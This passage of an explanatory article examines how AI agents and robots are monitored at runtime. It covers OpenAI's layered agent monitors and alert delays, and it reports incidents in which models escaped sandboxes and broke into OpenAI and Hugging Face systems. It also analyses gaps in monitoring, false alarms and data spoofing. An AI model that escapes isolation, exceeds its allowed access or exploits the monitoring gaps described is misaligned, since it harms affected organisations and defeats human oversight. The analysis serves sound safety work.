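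Layer 2 is an investigative agent that looks into the cases the reviewer flags. If an agent has used a colleague's password to finish a task, the reviewer may have only the recent part of the conversation, but the investigator can search the agent's whole history to find out whether the colleague had agreed. It can also run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need an immediate response and another for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

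Layer 3 applies to sensitive work and compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other telemetry and past incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

OpenAI says that urgent alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, but only where paging is switched on. Diario TI reports that staff can be paged at any hour only for training of the most advanced models. Alerts from other work reach staff during office hours, so one raised at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic because there are too many false alarms. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

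### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol when the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the report, the models did this while trying to solve the test problems, and nobody had intended it.

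The monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer does not intend, were not running during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models had reduced safeguards. But CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool had flagged earlier activity on 27 June. OpenAI let the run continue for a week, until one of its services failed on 4 July. A better detector would not have helped that week unless someone had acted on its warning.

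OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded monitors running. It says the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in. This was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the original incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes its staff could then have stopped the agents long before they reached any outside system.

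The replay is evidence that the new monitors can recognise this incident, but a live test would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to the incident, so the company knew what they would have to find. This is like testing a pedestrian detector on its own training photographs. Even if the trial was fair, one detection in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that catches only 5% of similar incidents.

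A replay of an attack also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would cause on an ordinary day, or how quickly people would respond. The original incident happened during an evaluation, and alerts from evaluations currently reach staff only during office hours. A 30-hour warning would leave staff time to act if it came on a weeknight, but it would run out over a weekend unless the system paused the work by itself. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's account gives no detection rates.

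In September, an OpenAI model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still under way at that point, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

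This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to find an event nobody had pointed out to them, and a person responded. But it happened in the only kind of work for which OpenAI pages staff at any hour. The company also knows about this case because the monitors caught it. If the monitors had missed another escape that month, it might not appear in any account, so one published success can't establish how often they succeed.

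### Review afterwards or a check before each action

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. Much of OpenAI's internal monitoring instead reviews actions after the agent takes them. For internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs, the reviewer checks the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the limited amount of text the agent can process at once). A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

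The table converts the published delays into actions for an agent that acts every 2 seconds.

| Delay | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| From an order to stop to the end of model output | At most 35 seconds | 17 |
| From the September breach to the alert | At most 15 minutes | 450 |
| From the September breach to human review | At most 18 minutes | 540 |
| From the escape to the alert in the replay | About 30 minutes | 900 |
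| Between checks, under OpenAI's plan | At most 30 minutes | 900 |

The delays can also add up. If an agent misbehaves just after a check, 30 minutes may pass before the next one. If the alert then takes 15 minutes to reach a person, the agent will have taken 1,350 actions, not counting those it takes while the reviewer and the investigator work. With 100 agents working in parallel, the total is 135,000 actions.

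The 35 seconds come from Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number and that each request for model output triggers a check of whether that job may continue. Once a monitor or a person has ended the job, the system refuses further requests. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests as a precaution. Stopping the model does not undo what the agent has already done, so an agent stopped halfway through updating the invoices could leave some corrected and others wrong.

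Judging whether an agent's action is wise takes far more computing than checking whether its job may continue, which only requires looking up a number. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the record, so that 450 actions produce 225,000 tokens. A reviewer that reads the record once, at the end, reads each token once. One that rereads the whole record before every action has to read about 51 million tokens, or 225 times as many. Storing the results of earlier computations can reduce the extra work considerably. Reading only the ten latest actions each time lowers the total to about 2.25 million tokens, but the reviewer could then miss a plan that develops slowly.

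Checks before each action also slow the agent. If an agent takes 450 actions in 15 minutes, a 2-second check before each one stretches the work to 30 minutes. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending messages, deleting files and changing permissions, have to be checked beforehand, as with the delivery robot's lid. Checking only these adds much less time. If they are 5% of the actions and each check takes 10 seconds, the work takes just under 19 minutes.

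*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak model catches more misbehaviour by a stronger one when it has more computing time for its review, and that the extra time helps more when it can also read the stronger model's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions about its work also improves the results. Both methods are easier to use after the agent has finished, when nobody is waiting for the answer. The choice of reviewing model matters too. OpenAI says monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two sister models, though it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

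During training, reviewing afterwards also lets the model keep learning while an investigation runs. OpenAI leaves the training reward unchanged when a monitor flags a sample. Lowering the reward would train the model to avoid being flagged, which could make the monitor's verdicts less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Customers get a different version of the system, which covers some uses of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation so that the user can review what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases, so if a customer has not arranged for anyone to receive the alerts, there may be no human response. Privacy commitments can also limit how much of the conversation the monitor can access.

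### Monitorability

How well monitoring works depends partly on the agent. The *Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is close to the "assessability" that Máté and colleagues made one of their two pillars of trustworthiness. How easy an agent is to monitor does not determine how good its work is.

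According to the primer, effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. For the shop's agent, a mistake might be a wrong tax rate in the corrected invoices, and an unauthorised action might be opening the staff payroll. An unapproved strategy is harder to spot because each step can be acceptable on its own. For example, the agent could cancel every disputed invoice, which would end the complaints without fixing the billing code. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the whole sequence of steps with the purpose of the task.

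The absence of alerts is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well. UK AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand well how effective they are or where they fail. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block actions hide what a model would have done without them. If the shop's permission system refuses every attempt to open the payroll, the staff can count the attempts but cannot tell what the agent would have done with the data.

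Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the most advanced models it tested were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer written reasoning usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A company that replaces the model inside an agent therefore has to test its monitor again, even if the tools, permissions and monitor stay the same.

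## How far can the monitor itself be relied on?

A failed monitor is easy to overlook because a working one also raises no alarm when nothing is wrong. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor as carefully as the machine it checks.

### Four ways to test a monitor

The cheapest test is to replay recorded data. Engineers run the monitor on logs of past trips, some of which ended in failure, and count the detections and false alarms. They can also compare two versions of a monitor on the same trips. But the logs don't show what would have happened if an alarm had changed the robot's behaviour. For example, if the monitor would have stopped the robot at the kerb, the log doesn't show what an approaching bus would have done next.

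Recordings can also contain less evidence than their size suggests. When Dario and colleagues set aside some of the training images for validation in their runway tests, they kept all images of the same runway in the same set, because such images are too alike to count as independent. Their 2,212 test images show only 79 runways, or about 28 images of each.

Real faults are rare, so engineers also inject artificial ones, for example by adding noise to images or delaying messages. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes injecting faults into a planner's commands in simulated driving. Each method was tested in 108 faulty runs, including a baseline with no runtime assurance. The baseline is needed to tell whether a monitor helped or the traffic was easy.

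Injected faults can reveal errors that ordinary tests miss. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes four drones that each stayed within their own limits but together broke three mission rules. The monitors on the individual drones reported no violation, while a central monitor that combined their data detected all three. But when messages were lost or jammed, the central monitor wrongly reported no violation three times in total. In one case, it left a jammed drone's transmissions out of the group total, so the group appeared to be within its limit. A safer monitor would report "unknown" when data are missing.

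In a simulator, engineers can run the same scene with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, explains that they can then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and the times it intervened needlessly. These counts depend on how realistic the simulator is and on which dangers its designers included.

The last method, often called shadow mode, is to run the monitor on a live system without giving it control of the machine. The monitor receives real data and records the alarms it would have raised, and engineers can then check what happened after each one. They lose this evidence once the monitor is allowed to act, because when it stops a robot, nobody can be sure that the robot would otherwise have hit something.

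Silent operation measures false alarms much faster than missed detections. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and one trip in 1,000 involves a real emergency. If the monitor raises false alarms on 50 trips in a day, that day's data are enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But showing with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of emergencies would take about two months, because it requires 59 emergencies without a miss. Silent operation also can't test whether the robot would have stopped in time or how an operator would have reacted.

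### Harm prevented and work lost

A monitor that rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures: the monitor's safety benefit (safety gain), the danger that remains (residual hazard) and the useful work lost (availability cost). Dario and colleagues apply these measures to the three monitors on their runway detector. The table gives their results per 1,000 images.

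| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Detector's internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors catch just under half of the errors but also reject 39% of the correct results. Some of that loss is intentional, because the test set includes images from outside the operating domain, which the first monitor is supposed to reject even when the detector is right. Dario and colleagues still consider the loss too great for safety-critical use.

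These figures treat each image separately, so they don't show whether an alarm leaves time for a useful response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (*RESCUE*, 2026) measured this with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulation every few steps, then restored each state and tried different responses from it.

Whether the robot could still succeed depended heavily on the response. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot was likely to succeed if it continued. Adding the option of a short recovery script, in which the arm backed away before trying again, raised the number to 34. For a deliberately weakened robot, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

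The researchers also calculated when it was worth stopping a run and starting again. They counted a reset as equal to ten typical successful runs, or 970 steps. Every failed run timed out at step 220 and needed a reset anyway, so an alarm could save only the remaining steps. One monitor, which checked whether the arm had stopped making progress, detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133, with 87 steps left. It therefore saved about 76 steps per failed run (0.88 × 87).

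Each false alarm added about 1,200 steps, mainly for the reset and the new attempt. There were 6.3 successful runs for every failed one, so the monitor would save as many steps as it added at a false alarm rate of 76 / (6.3 × 1,200), or about 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set the threshold to give 5%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save steps overall only if its false alarm rate were below about 3%. A monitor modelled on the one in *SAFE* had a false alarm rate of 26.5% in use, against a target of 5%.

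The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing. They passed none of the 15 comparisons that measured their losses against those of a policy of never intervening. A timer that used no sensor data and stopped every run at step 168 had much smaller losses than the progress monitor.

These results are a strong argument against choosing a monitor by its detection rate alone, but they don't show that monitors are useless. The failures in these simulations only wasted time. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it. By the same calculation, the progress monitor would break even at a false alarm rate of about 11%, so its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. The frequency of failures matters too. The monitor modelled on *SAFE* saved time in three of six tests with weakened robots, and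 it saved the most where 34% of runs failed.

There were also few truly different tests, because the 481 task variants came from only ten basic tasks. If the variants are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the progress monitor's extra resets per completed task is 0.03–0.14. Allowing for the similarity between variants widens it to 0.02–0.28.

### Why most alarms can be false

When real hazards are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a real hazard is present in 1 check out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of hazards but also raises an alarm in 1% of the checks without one. In a million checks there are 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms in total, 95 are real, or 0.94%.

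At ten checks a second, this monitor produces about 360 false alarms an hour. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every hazard would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A conformal threshold can limit the false alarm rate, but most alarms could still be false because hazards are so rare.

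An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require several bad readings in a row. If errors were independent, three false readings in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

But consecutive errors usually have the same cause. A reflection from a parked van that causes a false radar reading will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false readings an hour then come in about 72 groups averaging five readings each. Since 64% of the groups last at least three readings, the confirmation rule still allows about 46 false alarms an hour.

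Grouping gives the operator one alarm for each group of readings instead of one for each reading. This reduces interruptions, but it groups the real alarms too. If a real hazard lasts two seconds, it covers 20 checks, so the robot meets one only about every five and a half hours, and in that time the operator receives about 250 false alarms. Grouping can also hide a new danger, such as a bus that arrives while the alarm about the van is still active, so the monitor should issue a new alarm whenever the situation gets worse.

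Checking a detection with a different kind of sensor is more effective than repeating the measurement with the same one. A reflection that causes a false radar detection for several seconds will usually not appear as a vehicle in the camera image. But a real hazard may go unconfirmed if only one of the sensors can detect it, so the robot should still slow down when their readings conflict.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

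Engineers often accept many false alarms because a missed hazard seems worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the cry wolf effect, in which operators who often experience false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond to fewer alarms. An alarm threshold chosen to avoid missing hazards can therefore reduce overall safety.

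Warning drivers earlier can make more alerts seem false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that an early alert gives a driver more time to prepare, but it also leaves more time for the threat to disappear, and if it does, the alert seems false. Drivers may then be less likely to comply with the next one.

The experiments have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. The paper also cites simulator studies that found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One study found that unreliability had a benefit, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

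*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from hospital patient monitors were false. Nurses in intensive care faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or switched them off inappropriately. US regulators have linked deaths to this alarm fatigue.

Other counts are very different. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a figure of about 40 alarms per patient per hour, of which only 15.3% were false and 70.8% were valid. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. A brief drop in oxygen can trigger a valid alarm and correct itself within seconds, before a nurse can act. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, about 70% of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing to the nurses' work. A company that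 monitors robots should therefore count both the alarms that were technically correct and those that led to a useful action.

It should also record how long people take to respond. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a neonatal unit where an alarm repeats if the problem lasts 45 seconds and no nurse has silenced or paused the alarm. The researchers had earlier used the low number of repeated alarms as evidence that monitoring in the unit was safe. Forty-five seconds is far too long for a moving robot, so an unanswered alarm should trigger a fallback.

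The hospital figures show that trained professionals can stop responding to alarms even when lives are at stake. But we can't predict from them how many false alarms a robot operator will tolerate, because nurses can walk to the bedside and examine the patient, while a remote operator has only a video feed and some sensor data.

### When the monitor and the system fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables both the system and its monitor. In the runway tests, for example, Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, and the detector made errors on 82% of them. The monitor that reads the detector's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, compared with 20% on ordinary images, because the noise had also distorted those values.

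The monitor that checks simple image properties, such as brightness, rejected every noisy image. It did not depend on the detector's neural network, but it was only partly independent because it used the same camera. With medium frost-like blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the two monitors together caught only 29% of those errors.

Shared training data can have a similar effect, since two networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If the main computer and the monitor share a power supply, a motor that draws too much current can lower the voltage and restart both at once.

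Remote monitoring adds more dependencies that the monitor and the machine share. Ali and colleagues list cloud outages, wrong settings, unsafe model updates and stolen credentials among the failures that can affect a machine partly controlled through the cloud. If a company runs its route planning and its monitoring on the same cloud service, one outage can stop both.

Engineers can look for weaknesses shared by the system and its monitor by listing what each one needs and finding the items on both lists. The lists should include software updates and written requirements, because if the same wrong speed limit is copied into both programs, the monitor will miss the error. Engineers can then disable each shared item during a test. If the monitor fails completely, a separate watchdog timer can trigger a fallback that needs neither the monitor nor the main computer. The timer will not detect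 a monitor that keeps sending its regular signal while calculating the wrong answer.

### False or altered data

Bad data can come from attacks as well as accidental faults. An attacker may deceive a sensor, change a message on its way to the monitor, or edit the records afterwards. Each attack needs a different defence.

The best defence against a spoofed sensor is a second source that the same attack can't easily reach. For example, a robot can compare its satellite position with the movement of its wheels. If the satellite receiver shows that the robot moved 40 metres in one second and the wheel sensors show 1.5 metres, at least one of them is wrong. The 40-metre reading also fails a plausibility check, because the robot can't travel that fast.

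A slow change is harder to detect. If the satellite position drifts by 10 centimetres a second, each step looks plausible, but after a minute the position is wrong by 6 metres. Engineers can also compare the satellite and wheel measurements of movement over the full minute. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot covers 90 metres. If wheel slip accounts for at most 3% of that, or 2.7 metres, it can't explain a 6-metre difference.

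The sender can protect a message by attaching an authentication code, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A counter in each message lets the receiver also reject old messages that an attacker sends again. But authentication shows only where a message came from and that nobody changed it. A sensor that receives a false signal will still send its wrong reading with a valid code, and an attacker who steals the key can attach a valid code to any message.

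Each stored record can include a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old record also has to change every later one. The company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint on a separate system, because otherwise an attacker could rewrite the whole chain or delete its end. An AI software agent's logs should be stored where the agent has no permission to write.

Stricter checks will also reject some genuine data, for example when a wheel spins on ice. Treating rejected data as missing, and missing data as "unknown", at least avoids the false all-clears that the jammed drones gave. But an attacker who can't deceive the robot may still be able to stop it by repeatedly triggering its fallback.

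### The state of practice

Best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring AI systems after release are still "nascent", according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). This document, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

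Participants said they lacked trusted standards and agreed thresholds for action. The correct answers needed to check a system often arrive late or not at all, and logs can be scattered across many computers. Some participants said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, such as language models, so their findings apply more directly to software agents than to cars or robots. They also collected opinions and published accounts, which can show what the problems are but not how common each one is. Still, Naveed and colleagues reached a similar view in their review. They found that researchers often overlook practitioners' difficulties, and that engineers have few automated monitoring tools they can adapt to their own systems.

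Figures on what developers do in practice are old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey answered between April and June 2019. Thirty-four respondents answered the question on how they monitored their systems in operation. The most common method was checking that variables stayed within set ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that an action had produced the intended result (16%). When something went wrong, the most common responses were to notify a human operator (30%) and to hand over control to one (20%).

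The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but they may be percentages of answers. Respondents could choose several options, yet the figures for responses to a problem add up to about 100%. If the 34 people gave two answers each, an option with 29% of the answers would have been chosen by about 20 people, or nearly 60% of respondents.

The sample also differs from today's industry. Across the whole survey, 40% of respondents worked in the space sector and 9% in the car industry, and only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. A range check suits a battery voltage much better than the output of a neural network, so the results are weak evidence of how developers monitor learned systems now. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out how practice has changed.
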